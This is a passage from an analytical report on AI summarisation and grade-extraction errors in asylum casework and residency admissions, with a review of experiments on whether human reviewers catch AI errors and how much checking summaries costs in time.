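The tool's history after the pilots is confusing, partly because of the government's own wording. In *Asylum*, a written answer to a parliamentary question on 20 April 2026, the minister Norris (2026) lists two AI tools "in use" in asylum casework: the summarisation tool and Asylum Policy Search, a chat tool that finds and summarises the Home Office's information about claimants' countries. But Norris also states there that the summarisation tool "has not yet been rolled out operationally". This inconsistency could have led press reports to describe officials as already using the summaries.

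Eight days later, in another answer titled *Asylum*, Norris (2026) wrote that the tool had become operational on 27 April. That is the clearest official start date for live use, and it suggests that "in use" a week earlier referred loosely to the pilots or to launch preparations.

The second question asked how the Home Office makes sure that caseworkers don't receive inaccurate or incomplete summaries. Norris replied that officers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. He also mentioned regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, and an inbox where users of the policy search tool can report errors. He wrote that the same approach to evaluation and feedback was still "being set out" for the summaries, although the summary tool was already live.

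The answer doesn't mention specialists checking each summary before an officer sees it. If those checks ended with the pilots and the tool still performs as it did in 2024, specialists would have removed about 90 of every 1,000 summaries that officers now receive. An officer who read 20 summaries would have an 85% chance of seeing at least one such summary (1 − 0.91²⁰). The quality checks Norris describes apply to interviews and decisions, so they could miss a bad summary if the decision happened to be sound.

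In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critical briefing from the Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, Alsherif and Deen (2026) state that caseworkers don't have to check the tool's output against the original. This doesn't contradict the minister, because an officer can read the whole transcript, as the rules require, without comparing it with the summary sentence by sentence. The briefing also reports that claimants, the people most likely to recognise a mistake, aren't told about the tool and can't see or correct the summary of their own interview.

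According to Alsherif and Deen, the tool uses GPT-4o, which was already an old model when the tool launched. A current model would probably make fewer errors, so 9% may overstate the error rate of a system that an admissions office bought today. But outsiders can't repeat the test with a newer model because the Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt. The briefing is less careful with the pilot's survey than with its other evidence. It states that 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the outputs, but that figure is based on only 26 respondents from the 60 officers in one phase.

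The Home Office's own evaluation recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages of any rollout and a full evaluation afterwards. In April 2026, Norris answered a question about error rates but gave only the pilots' figures. No error rate from live use seems to have appeared since.

### Wrong grades in residency applications

The Cortex episode is closer to admissions, though it concerns extracted grades rather than prose. Residency programmes in the United States receive most applications through the AAMC's Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS). From July 2025, the AAMC automatically registered every ERAS programme for free access to Cortex. Programmes had previously bought the software and gone through a full introduction. Many of the new users skipped that introduction, according to Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025).

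Clerkship grades matter a lot to these programmes, which have had fewer numbers for comparing applicants since Step 1 of the medical licensing examination replaced numerical scores with pass/fail in 2022. But the grades are hard to compare because medical schools use more than 40 grading scales. Cortex tries to solve this by showing each applicant's grades in up to seven core clerkships, with a percentile rank beside each grade.

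Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025) explains how the software calculates the percentiles. The software finds the share of students at the school who received each grade in the same period, then places the applicant at the midpoint of the group that received the applicant's grade. If 80% passed a course and 20% failed, a pass is at the 60th percentile and a fail at the 10th.

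Converting grades to percentiles can turn a small reading error into a large one. Suppose 30% of a class received honours in surgery, 40% a high pass and 30% a pass. Honours would then convert to the 85th percentile and a pass to the 15th. If the software read an "H" as a "P", a student near the top of the class would appear near the bottom.

Programmes could begin reviewing applications on 24 September 2025. On 6 October, Thalamus responded publicly to reports of wrong grades. It advised programmes to verify grades against the official transcript and said they could hide the extracted grades. It also recommended that applicants not contact programmes about their transcripts.

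In a fuller account ten days later, Thalamus said that text recognition software had misread some transcripts because they were poor scans or lay at the wrong angle. The company stressed that the original documents in Cortex were always correct and denied that "AI hallucination" was the cause. In *GPT-5o-mini hallucinates medical residency applicant grades*, a post on the technology forum Hacker News, an applicant using the name medicalthrow blamed the model and presented the case as an example of what can happen when people use LLMs to extract information from PDFs.

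The company's description of the software makes its distinction hard to maintain. Thalamus says that an LLM itself recognizes the text in scanned transcripts, using context to interpret abbreviations and unusual layouts. A second step uses a model that the company calls GPT-5o-mini, probably OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to identify courses and grades. Thalamus warns in its methodology that such models may "fabricate structure from ambiguous transcript data". If an LLM outputs the wrong grade for a blurred letter, it would be difficult to tell whether it misread the page or filled a gap with something plausible.

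As a safeguard against bad scans, Cortex shows the officer a "View Transcript" link instead of a grade when the software can't read the grade with enough confidence or extracts too little text from the page. Before the season began, Thalamus had found many transcripts with low accuracy and withheld their grades in this way. The errors that reached programmes had therefore passed the company's checks.

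Such errors may be more common for international applicants. According to the methodology, their transcripts are more likely to be poorly photocopied, handwritten, upside down or in need of translation. An average accuracy figure could hide a much higher error rate for them, and Thalamus gives no separate figure.

### Why ten reports are not an error rate

By 16 October, Thalamus had received 10 reports of inaccurate grades among more than 4,000 customer inquiries that season. These reports made up about 0.25% of inquiries, but calculating an error rate would require dividing the number of wrong grades by the number of grades Thalamus displayed.

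The number of reports also depends on how often people check the extracted grades against the transcripts and tell the company about the errors they notice. Suppose Cortex displayed 70,000 grades and 490 were wrong. If reviewers checked 5% of the wrong grades and reported 40% of the errors they found, Thalamus would receive about ten reports (490 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 9.8). These percentages are invented, but they show that hundreds of errors could produce only ten reports.

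Thalamus stresses that faculty found the right grade in every reported case, but this is almost bound to be true, because a reviewer who didn't find the right grade would have had nothing to report. The reported cases therefore can't show how often reviewers accepted a wrong grade. The company also said there was no current evidence of any effect on interview offers, but a programme that never noticed an error couldn't have known that it affected an invitation.

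Other parts of the company's defence are stronger. Programmes can't filter, sort or automatically reject applicants by the extracted grades, so a misread grade couldn't by itself remove anyone from consideration. Reviewers also often need the transcript or the Medical Student Performance Evaluation for other information, and may see the correct grade there.

Thalamus also argued that only about 10% of residency programmes had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants by mid-October. That limits the number of affected decisions, but someone who applied to 20 programmes, each with a 10% chance of using Cortex, would have an 88% chance of applying to at least one that used it. Use probably grew later in the season. GradPilot's *Medical Schools Using AI to Screen Applicants*, a page from a company that helps applicants with their essays, gives a figure of roughly 1,500 programmes, or about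 30%, for the first cycle.

GradPilot also mentions a peer-reviewed audit in the medical journal *The Laryngoscope* that found persistent errors in the extracted grades. An independent audit would be better evidence than the complaints or the company's figures, but GradPilot doesn't give this one's authors, sample size or error rate. Its mention therefore supports little more than the claim that errors occurred, which Thalamus already accepts.

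### What 99.3% could mean for an applicant

To correct the grades, Thalamus ran each affected transcript through three OpenAI models and compared their outputs. It also extracted the grades again from the Medical Student Performance Evaluations, compared both sets with about 20,000 reference grades, and displayed whichever source was more accurate. The company reports that these steps raised accuracy above 99.3%. If it measured that accuracy against the reference grades, up to about 140 of the extracted grades it checked were still wrong.

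This measurement is much better evidence than the ten reports, but it covers only the software after the corrections. Programmes had been able to see extracted grades for about three weeks by then, and Thalamus gives no figure for that period, saying only that accuracy was consistent with earlier years. If the company used the same reference grades to choose between the sources and to measure the result, 99.3% is probably also a little too high.

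It's unclear what Thalamus's accuracy percentage counts. The company tracks both precision (the share of extracted grades that are right) and recall (the share of grades on the transcripts that the software finds), which correspond roughly to faithfulness and coverage. It published one overall figure, without saying whether a grade it replaced with a link counted as an error, a success or neither.

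The most natural reading is that each grade has a 99.3% chance of being right. If an applicant has seven grades and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong grade is

$$1 - 0.993^7 \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8%. A programme with 1,000 applicants would have about 48 with at least one wrong grade.

In practice, errors may cluster on badly scanned transcripts. At the other extreme, all seven grades on each faulty transcript would be wrong. The table compares these possibilities for 10,000 applicants with seven grades each. The last row uses the figure of more than 95% that Thalamus gives, but does not define, on its product page, *Cortex Application Screening*.

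| Accuracy of each grade | Pattern of errors | Wrong grades | Applicants with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | Independent | 490 | 480 (4.8%) |
| 99.3% | All seven on a transcript | 490 | 70 (0.7%) |
| 95% | Independent | 3,500 | 3,017 (30%) |

The first two rows have the same number of wrong grades, but one affects seven times as many people as the other. A reviewer may find seven wrong grades on one transcript odd enough to check the original, while a single wrong grade among six correct ones looks like an ordinary weakness in one course.

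Seven grades is a slight overestimate for the average applicant. In the sample that Thalamus used to develop the tool, 56.7% of medical schools had a core clerkship in neurology and 86% had one in family medicine, while nearly all had the other five. That makes an average of 6.4 grades, which lowers the result from 4.8% to 4.4%. Some schools give one grade for a group of clerkships, such as neurology, psychiatry and family medicine. Cortex copies this grade into each of the fields, so one misreading would appear as three weak grades.

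The unit matters just as much when comparing Cortex with the asylum tool. Cortex's 0.7% error rate probably counts single grades, while the asylum tool's 9% counts whole summaries, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean Cortex is more reliable. If each asylum summary contained 20 statements, and each statement had an independent 0.47% chance of being wrong, more than 99.5% of the statements would be correct, but 9% of the summaries would contain at least one error. A vendor could truthfully advertise either number, so an admissions office should ask for both the share of correct items and the share of applicants with at least one error.

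### Notice to applicants and the missing portal

Thalamus published its two statements online but did not email every applicant. It said it wanted to avoid "unnecessary panic or confusion" and had found no programme that relied on a wrong grade. It held a webinar for 190 representatives of medical schools on 14 October and planned another for applicants. It acknowledged that schools and programme leaders had called for a more public message and that many students wanted to see how their data appeared. It also apologised to those who would have liked wider notice.

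The decision not to tell everyone also limited what the company could learn. Applicants know their own grades and could have found errors faster than any reviewer, but they couldn't see the grades Cortex had extracted. An email to all of them would have produced few useful corrections unless it included those grades.

Thalamus promised to fix this by the season beginning in July 2026 with a portal where applicants and medical schools could view and confirm the extracted grades. If the portal worked as described, it could produce something close to a real error rate, since thousands of people would be checking grades they already knew.

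There is no clear sign that the portal appeared on time. Thalamus (2026) announced on 29 July 2026 that a faster and more intuitive experience for applicants would be available from 3 August. Slides for radiology programme coordinators from 14 August (Thalamus, 2026) listed many of the features applicants could now use, including a new dashboard, better calendar filters, a way to sign documents and a tool for ranking programmes, but did not list a page for checking extracted grades. The slides may have left it out because they were for programme staff, but that would be strange, since they covered Cortex and the applicants' side of the software in such detail.

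It is also unclear how far Thalamus has got with its plans for outside oversight. In October 2025 the company announced that it was forming an advisory board of students, medical schools and residency programmes. An undated AI information page from the company describes an ethical advisory board as a future body and lists its 2025 report on AI and ethics as "coming soon".

### Prose summaries in colleges

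No college seems to have published an error rate for prose summaries of applications. Liaison gives none for its summary feature, and the AAMC's model summaries describe fictional applicants. Cortex reads grades, but according to the AAMC it also uses AI to assess personal statements for interest in an academic career, starting in the same season that the wrong grades appeared. The AAMC's description includes no error rate for these assessments, and a wrong assessment would be harder to prove than a wrong grade.

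Medical schools have published more about models that screen applicants. GradPilot summarises studies of two such models. New York University's model, which sorts applications into invite, hold and reject, matched human screeners fairly well on clear cases and noticeably less well on the "hold" group. At the Zucker School of Medicine on Long Island, the model alone was 88% accurate on test data, and 96% accurate when combined with human reviewers. These figures measure agreement with people's decisions, so even perfect agreement would not be evidence that software can describe a file correctly.

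One reason for the difference is probably that summaries take more work to test. A school can compare a screening model with thousands of past decisions it already has, but to test a summary, somebody has to read the file and decide what the summary should have included. Still, a first estimate wouldn't take a huge effort. If officers checked 300 randomly chosen summaries against the full files and found 27 with a serious error, the true rate would probably lie between 6% and 13%. At Irvine, 300 files is about half of what one reader covers in a season.

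## Do the people who decide notice errors, and does the summary sway them?

Few if any experiments or usage logs show whether admissions officers open the file behind an AI summary, or how many of its errors they notice. In the most similar experiments, doctors and crowdworkers missed between about a fifth and three-quarters of the errors in AI-written material, depending on the task and the kind of error. Summaries can also change people's opinions more than they realise, especially when they read the summary before its source.

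### What admissions offices report

The best clue comes from a Purdue University research programme in which an LLM scored about 1,200 applicants' statements. Aggarwal and colleagues report that one coordinator reviewed the results in about four hours, an average of 12 seconds per applicant. The coordinator scanned the excerpts the LLM had quoted and confirmed that they justified the score, rather than rereading the statements in full. The statements were 500 to 2,000 words long, so even the shortest would take about two minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

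This kind of check can catch a score that has no basis in the text, but it can't reveal a passage that the LLM failed to quote. The coordinator also reviewed applicants in order of total score. When the researchers compared three models, the models' scores differed most for weak statements, by an average of four points or more out of 18 when the total was below 10. If the coordinator started at the top, they reviewed the applicants with the least certain scores last. Nobody counted how many errors the coordinator caught.

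A medical fellowship programme, which trains doctors who have finished residency, took more care. *Artificial Intelligence in Fellowship Leadership* describes how the programme used Llama, an open model, to extract chosen elements of each application into a structured summary. The programme director read the complete application, then checked that the summary was accurate and complete before sending both to faculty. Because the director had just read the application, they were well placed to notice omissions. Faculty may have had less reason to open the full application, since a colleague had already approved the summary.

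Isley and colleagues also tested whether the five admissions officers who rated essays for them could tell AI-written essays from human ones. Half of the essays were by AI, and most of the officers could tell the difference to some extent. Recognising a style of writing is a different skill from noticing that a summary contradicts a transcript, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the same officers would check summaries.

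### Trusting, checking and catching

An officer can distrust a summary and still use it, because she has hundreds of other files to read. She can also check a summary and miss the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism (suspecting that an AI answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies it reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. A study that records only the final decision can't show whether a person who accepted a false statement had checked it.

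People's own accounts of how carefully they check LLM output are weak evidence. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed reviewers of papers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of 656 reviewers who had used an LLM, 83.7% said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, but nobody observed them doing so. Better reviewers were also overrepresented in the survey, since 41% of those who answered a question about awards had won the conference's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers.

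Even experts who read the original can miss a serious error. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it.

Users' opinions of a tool are also a poor guide to whether it improves their work. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a tool that drafted follow-up questions for unemployment claims in Colorado. All eight adjudicators in the trial called it useful, but it did not measurably improve their work, and the average saving of four seconds per case could easily be due to chance. Similarly, the asylum officers who said in the pilots' survey that summaries helped them understand cases quickly could sincerely say so even if a summary left out half of what mattered.

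### How many errors do people catch?

The best-known experiment used replies to patients instead of summaries. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes this 2025 study by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors, and on average the physicians missed about two-thirds of these. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately.

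The result comes from 20 people and four errors, and different errors could have produced a very different figure. It is still a warning for admissions offices, because the physicians were trained professionals doing a familiar task. They also had to produce a reply, which probably made them read the draft more closely than an officer reads a summary she doesn't have to edit. The Home Office's specialists would have rejected 90 of every 1,000 summaries. If asylum officers missed flawed summaries at the same rate as the physicians, they would overlook about 60 of those 90.

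Doctors at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, worked on a task closer to summarising an application. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared two accounts of each of 100 hospital stays, one by the patient's own doctors and one by an LLM. Ten residents edited the accounts without knowing who had written them. They studied a patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve an account. Eight senior physicians then made 200 paired comparisons of the edited versions.

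The senior physicians rated the versions that began as LLM drafts as more complete. But they judged the doctor-written version freer of false statements in 26% of comparisons, and the LLM-drafted version freer of them in 9.5%. Most of these differences were slight. The residents had changed 31.5% of the text in the LLM drafts and 44.8% in the doctors' accounts. A hospital that treated light editing as a sign of accuracy would therefore have wrongly concluded that the LLM-drafted versions were freer of false statements.

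William Small, the lead author, said in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) that busy people easily copy and paste text without thinking about the consequences of an error. That may well explain the result, but the study can't prove it. The researchers didn't plant errors, so they don't know how many the residents missed, and the LLM drafts may have contained more false statements to begin with. The tool also relied on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had to summarise its own earlier summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. A current model can read much longer records directly and would probably leave the residents fewer errors to find.

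Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment that shows how much the kind of error matters. They showed 2,784 American crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a statement above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the statements, so they knew which were wrong. They scored each person on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong statements.

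| Error in the statement | Share caught | A similar error in a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% | A grade average of 3.1 instead of 3.7 |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% | A grade from the row above |
| Number that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% | A French mark of 14 out of 20 reported as a mediocre 70% |

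The first two rows are encouraging for extraction, but the source was a single table on the same screen, and the participants' only job was to decide whether the number was right. An admissions officer would first have to find the right page of the transcript, and her job is to judge the applicant. Blanchard and colleagues note that people who are trying to complete a task seldom question whether a statement is true unless prompted. So 82% is probably close to the best an office could expect from people checking copied numbers, unless they are much more skilled than crowdworkers.

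The participants also rejected correct values. One table came with a correct number that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. An admissions officer who changed a correct value in a summary because it looked wrong would add an error.

Beck and colleagues asked some participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected one. These participants accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower. An admissions office that required a written correction for every reported error might receive fewer reports for the same reason, and could mistake the drop for an improvement in the software.

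None of the errors in the emissions experiment was an omission, so someone who catches most wrong digits could still miss every fact a summary leaves out.

### When a wrong suggestion replaces a right answer

An unnoticed error does the most harm when the officer would have got the fact right without the summary. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of harm in a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the eligibility rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

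Caseworkers working alone answered 49% of the questions correctly. To measure the effect of a single suggestion, the researchers looked at 35 questions, mostly harder ones, that some participants had seen with a wrong suggestion. A correct suggestion raised accuracy on these questions from 38% to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points.

The effect varied greatly with difficulty. If suggestions are right with probability *p*, they help on average only when *p* is greater than

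$$\frac{\text{loss from a wrong suggestion}}{\text{loss from a wrong suggestion} + \text{gain from a correct one}}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the trial's results.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Accuracy needed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

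On hard questions, even a chatbot that was usually wrong could help, because the caseworkers answered so few of them correctly on their own. On easy questions, it had to be right more than about 81% of the time to help, though this figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. Most facts in an admissions file are easy, since an officer with the transcript open will nearly always read the grade correctly. A summary therefore has to be very accurate to improve on the officer's own reading.

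The caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy correlated at only 0.04 with its actual accuracy, and they agreed with a poor chatbot about as often as with a good one. The researchers had asked them not to use Google or other tools, so they had no source to check. The trial is therefore better evidence about admissions officers who decide from the summary alone than about those who check it against the application file.

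A wrong suggestion can mislead radiologists even when they have the source in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, discusses this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

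The most experienced radiologists read 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Mammograms take judgment to interpret, so a radiologist may doubt her own reading, while an admissions officer looking at a printed grade would not. The result probably applies better to questions that also take judgment, such as whether a letter is enthusiastic or merely polite.

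### Does the summary change the reader's opinion?

A summary can sway an officer even if she later reads the file. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 278 Americans who imagined buying four products for a friend. For each product, they first read the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four of the reviews, and the others read the reviews first. All participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers edited Amazon's summaries to create matching positive and negative versions, so the summary and the reviews sometimes contradicted each other.

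Wang and colleagues measured a summary's influence as

$$\text{influence} = (\text{rating after} - \text{rating before}) \times v$$

where *v* is 1 for a positive summary and −1 for a negative one. If a negative summary lowers someone's rating from 4 to 2, its influence is 2. The table shows the influence on people's attitude to the product that the researchers' statistical model implies for someone with an average earlier rating.

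| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |

A negative summary that came first lowered ratings by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Positive summaries had much less effect, perhaps partly because the seller's description had already raised ratings, leaving less room to rise.

Liaison's advice to start with the summary therefore puts it where summaries had the most influence in this experiment. Carla Dunn's officer would first learn that Carla's grades fell. The officer might well change her mind after reading the teacher's letter. The reviews influenced people about equally whether they came first or second, and when the reviews and the summary conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. But everyone in the experiment had to read the reviews, whereas an officer who is short of time can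 stop at the summary.

The participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although it had changed their rating more than the reviews had in about 27% to 28%. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and helpfulness is not quite the same as influence, since a shopper might call a summary unhelpful because it had misled her. The gap is still a good reason not to rely on an admissions officer's statement that a summary made no difference to her.

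UC San Diego reports another experiment, in which 70 people read either original product reviews or only LLM summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.

The researchers chose examples in which the summary drastically changed the tone, for instance from negative to positive. The experiment is therefore evidence of how a badly slanted summary can affect someone who never sees the source, as might happen during triage, but its result is a poor estimate of the average effect. The tone changed in about 26% of the summaries in their wider test, so even if every such change had the full effect, the average difference across all summaries would be about 8 points (0.26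 × 32). Alessa suggests that the impact could be greater when the stakes are high, but people might also read more carefully then, and this experiment can't show which is true.

ICML provides the best evidence that access to LLMs need not change decisions. The organisers randomly assigned a large set of papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned LLMs, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge the work. Kim and colleagues found almost the same acceptance rate under both policies (27.0% and 26.5%).

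The trial compared lower LLM use with higher use, because some reviewers used LLMs despite the ban. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using one, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. The acceptance rate might also stay the same if LLMs led reviewers to overrate some papers and underrate others. One reviewer did say that an LLM may sometimes have influenced them to change their final judgment. Acceptance rates would be even less informative in admissions, because a college with a limited number of places could admit the same share of applicants however badly the summaries distorted individual files.

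### Reasons to expect better from officers

Admissions officers know their criteria and have to answer for their recommendations, unlike shoppers and crowdworkers. Their knowledge should help most with the errors that the crowdworkers were worst at catching. The crowdworkers had learned the rules for counting emissions from a short tutorial, while an officer who reads French applications every year will know that 14 out of 20 is a good mark. Experience also protected the radiologists somewhat, but the most experienced still misread more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong.

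The effect of accountability is harder to judge. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants the chance of a bonus for high accuracy, and it made no meaningful difference. But the bonus was only £0.75, which is hardly comparable to professional responsibility. The physicians and radiologists were used to real responsibility, but they took part in simulations where no patient could be harmed, so they may be more careful at work.

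Evidence from live use partly supports this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that clinicians in hospital pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies available to them and nearly always had to edit those they did use, so they don't seem to have accepted the drafts blindly. But people can edit a text thoroughly without removing its errors, as the NYU Langone residents may have done when they rewrote almost a third of each LLM draft.

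Some people also distrust AI from the start, and this seems to make them better at catching errors. In the emissions experiment, people with more negative attitudes to AI accepted fewer wrong values and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct ones. These attitudes predicted performance better than age or sex did. Fewer than half of the participants answered the attitude survey, and the finding is a correlation, so an office can't assume that making its staff more suspicious would help them catch errors.

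Too much distrust also does harm. In the Los Angeles trial, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when every chatbot suggestion was correct. An admissions officer who ignores an accurate summary is better off than those caseworkers, because she can read the file instead. She mainly loses time, unless she overlooks something in the file that was in the summary.

The best argument for summaries is that officers who read about 580 files in a season surely miss facts themselves, and an accurate summary could draw their attention to a sentence on the last page of a letter. In Los Angeles, chatbots that were right at least 96% of the time raised caseworkers' overall accuracy by 27 percentage points, while chatbots that were right 53% to 73% of the time raised it by 8 points. The NYU Langone drafts were also more complete than the accounts busy doctors wrote. A fair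 test in admissions would compare officers who have summaries with officers who read the same files without them under normal time pressure, and count the important facts each group missed.

A second reader should catch more errors. If each reader independently noticed 30% of the flawed summaries, roughly the physicians' rate, at least one of them would notice 51% (1 − 0.7²). The gain would be smaller if both started from the same summary. Beck and colleagues also warn that when people who check the same AI suggestion agree, the result can look more reliable than it is.

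## How much reading does a summary save once it is checked?

An officer can check every statement in a summary in less than half the time it takes to read the file, but probably only if each statement links to its source. Checking for omissions without software means reading the whole file, so the summary then saves no time. These estimates come from simple arithmetic with partly invented numbers, because nobody seems to have timed admissions officers checking summaries.

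### Reading times without AI

In a survey of admissions leaders at more than 300 four-year colleges, fewer than 5% used AI to review written application materials in the 2024–25 cycle (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*).

The best figure for how long it takes to review a whole file comes from a lawsuit over the use of race in admissions at the University of North Carolina (UNC). Readers there said they could complete about five applications an hour, or one every 12 minutes (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, 2021). A file can be 30 pages long, and the reader also has to rate the applicant and write a comment defending the recommendation. About 40 readers share some 43,500 applications, or nearly 1,100 each, almost twice the load at Irvine.

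The court's figures aren't fully consistent. Reading every application once, at five an hour, would take 8,700 hours, but 40 people reading 30 hours a week for the six-month season would have about 31,000 hours. Second readings and seasonal staff who work only part of the season may explain much of the gap. The average file may also take longer than 12 minutes.

Other colleges report similar times. At Rice University, two officers read and discuss each file together. The university's *Rice receives record 20,898 applications* (2018) gives their pace as six to ten files an hour, which works out to 12 to 20 minutes of staff time per file. The University of Pennsylvania's *Olympic Medals and College Admission* describes pairs who split a file and spend about eight minutes each on their part. Yvonne Romero da Silva, Rice's vice president for enrollment, said that an officer reading alone at another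 college often gets 25 to 30 files a day. That would leave 16 to 19 minutes per file in an eight-hour day without breaks.

British admissions officers spend little time reading the applicant's own words. Fryer and Jones (2023) received 68 answers about particular courses for *How do Admissions Professionals use the UCAS personal statement*. The median time officers spent reading a personal statement was two minutes, or 90 seconds at the research-intensive Russell Group universities. Officers read 39% of statements in a minute or less.

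### What tired and hurried readers miss

The fair comparison for a summary is the officer it would help, who reads at the speeds above, rather than a perfect reader. No study seems to have counted how many important facts officers miss at those speeds, so the evidence is indirect.

The British survey is the most worrying. In about two-thirds of the answers, respondents said that officers look in personal statements for mitigating circumstances or other context, but 11 respondents volunteered that they only skim. Six officers assessed academic potential and at least two other things in under 90 seconds. At that speed, an officer could easily miss a sentence about a parent's illness. Bucknell University's *Some Elite Colleges Review an Application in Less Time* (2018) cites a Wall Street Journal story in which officers at some elite US colleges said they didn't have time to read an entire file.

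Tiredness and the order of the files also affect reviewers' judgments. Romero da Silva doubted that the 30th application of the day gets the same consideration as the first five or ten. In interviews for *BiasEye* (2024), a study of software for screening applicants, one reviewer said that fatigue led to worse decisions and made average scores more tempting as the work went on. According to the study, an outstanding applicant can also overshadow the others, while a run of weak files can raise an average applicant's score. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports that people judging a sequence most often rank later items higher. An LLM that summarises each file in a separate run avoids both fatigue and order effects.

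Hurried readers may also decide too early. *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* (2022) suggests that an evaluator may reach a preliminary conclusion from one signal, such as a red flag in a recommendation letter, and then only skim the rest. A summary might not prevent this, since its first sentence could become the signal. *Mission-aligned residency application review*, a guide from the American Academy of Family Physicians, warns that filters and quick screening tools frequently miss qualified candidates.

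Some figures for human accuracy exist, but they measure judgment more than attention. According to an audit summary among the University of California regents' papers, Berkeley's readers correctly assessed only about 60% of practice applications during training, before the campus let them rate real ones. A reader could notice every fact in a practice file and still give the wrong rating. Liu, Lim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Objective and Unbiased Decision Assessments with LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Attention Networks*, found that one university's shortlisting matched its final decisions about 82% of the time. Interviews took place between the two, so some mismatches may reflect new information.

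Final decisions are an even poorer guide to how well people read applications. The California State Auditor (2020) found that in 2019–20 UCLA's College of Letters and Science admitted only 18% of the applicants its readers had rated "Recommend for Admission", about 1,000 people, and admitted more than 1,100 with lower ratings. If decisions depart from ratings this often, an office can't use them to judge its readers or its summaries.

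### The arithmetic of checking

Let *R* be the minutes an officer needs to read the file, *s* the minutes to read the summary, *n* the number of statements in it, and *c* the minutes to check one statement against the file. Reading the summary and checking every statement takes

$$s + nc$$

The table uses UNC's 12 minutes for *R*. The other values are invented but plausible: one minute to read a summary of 15 statements, 15 seconds to check a statement with a source link, and a minute to check one without.

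| What the officer does | Minutes per file | Hours for 43,500 files |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the file, with no summary | 12 | 8,700 |
| Reads only the summary | 1 | 725 |
| Checks every statement, with source links | 4.75 | 3,444 |
| Checks every statement, without source links | 16 | 11,600 |
| Reads the summary, then the whole file to look for omissions | 13 | 9,425 |

Checking statements saves time only if

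$$c < \frac{R - s}{n}$$

which here is 11/15 of a minute, or 44 seconds. An officer can easily check a linked grade in that time. Finding the basis for "a committed student" in an unlinked 30-page file would take much longer.

The limit depends heavily on *R*. If a UNC file takes 20 minutes rather than 12, the officer can spend up to 76 seconds checking each statement, and even the check without links saves four minutes. The asylum officers saved 23 minutes on average without links, perhaps because their transcripts took over an hour to review. But if the officer spends three of UNC's 12 minutes writing the comment, which a summary doesn't avoid, the limit falls to 32 seconds. Offices with short files therefore have the least to gain. A summary of a British personal statement could save two minutes at most.

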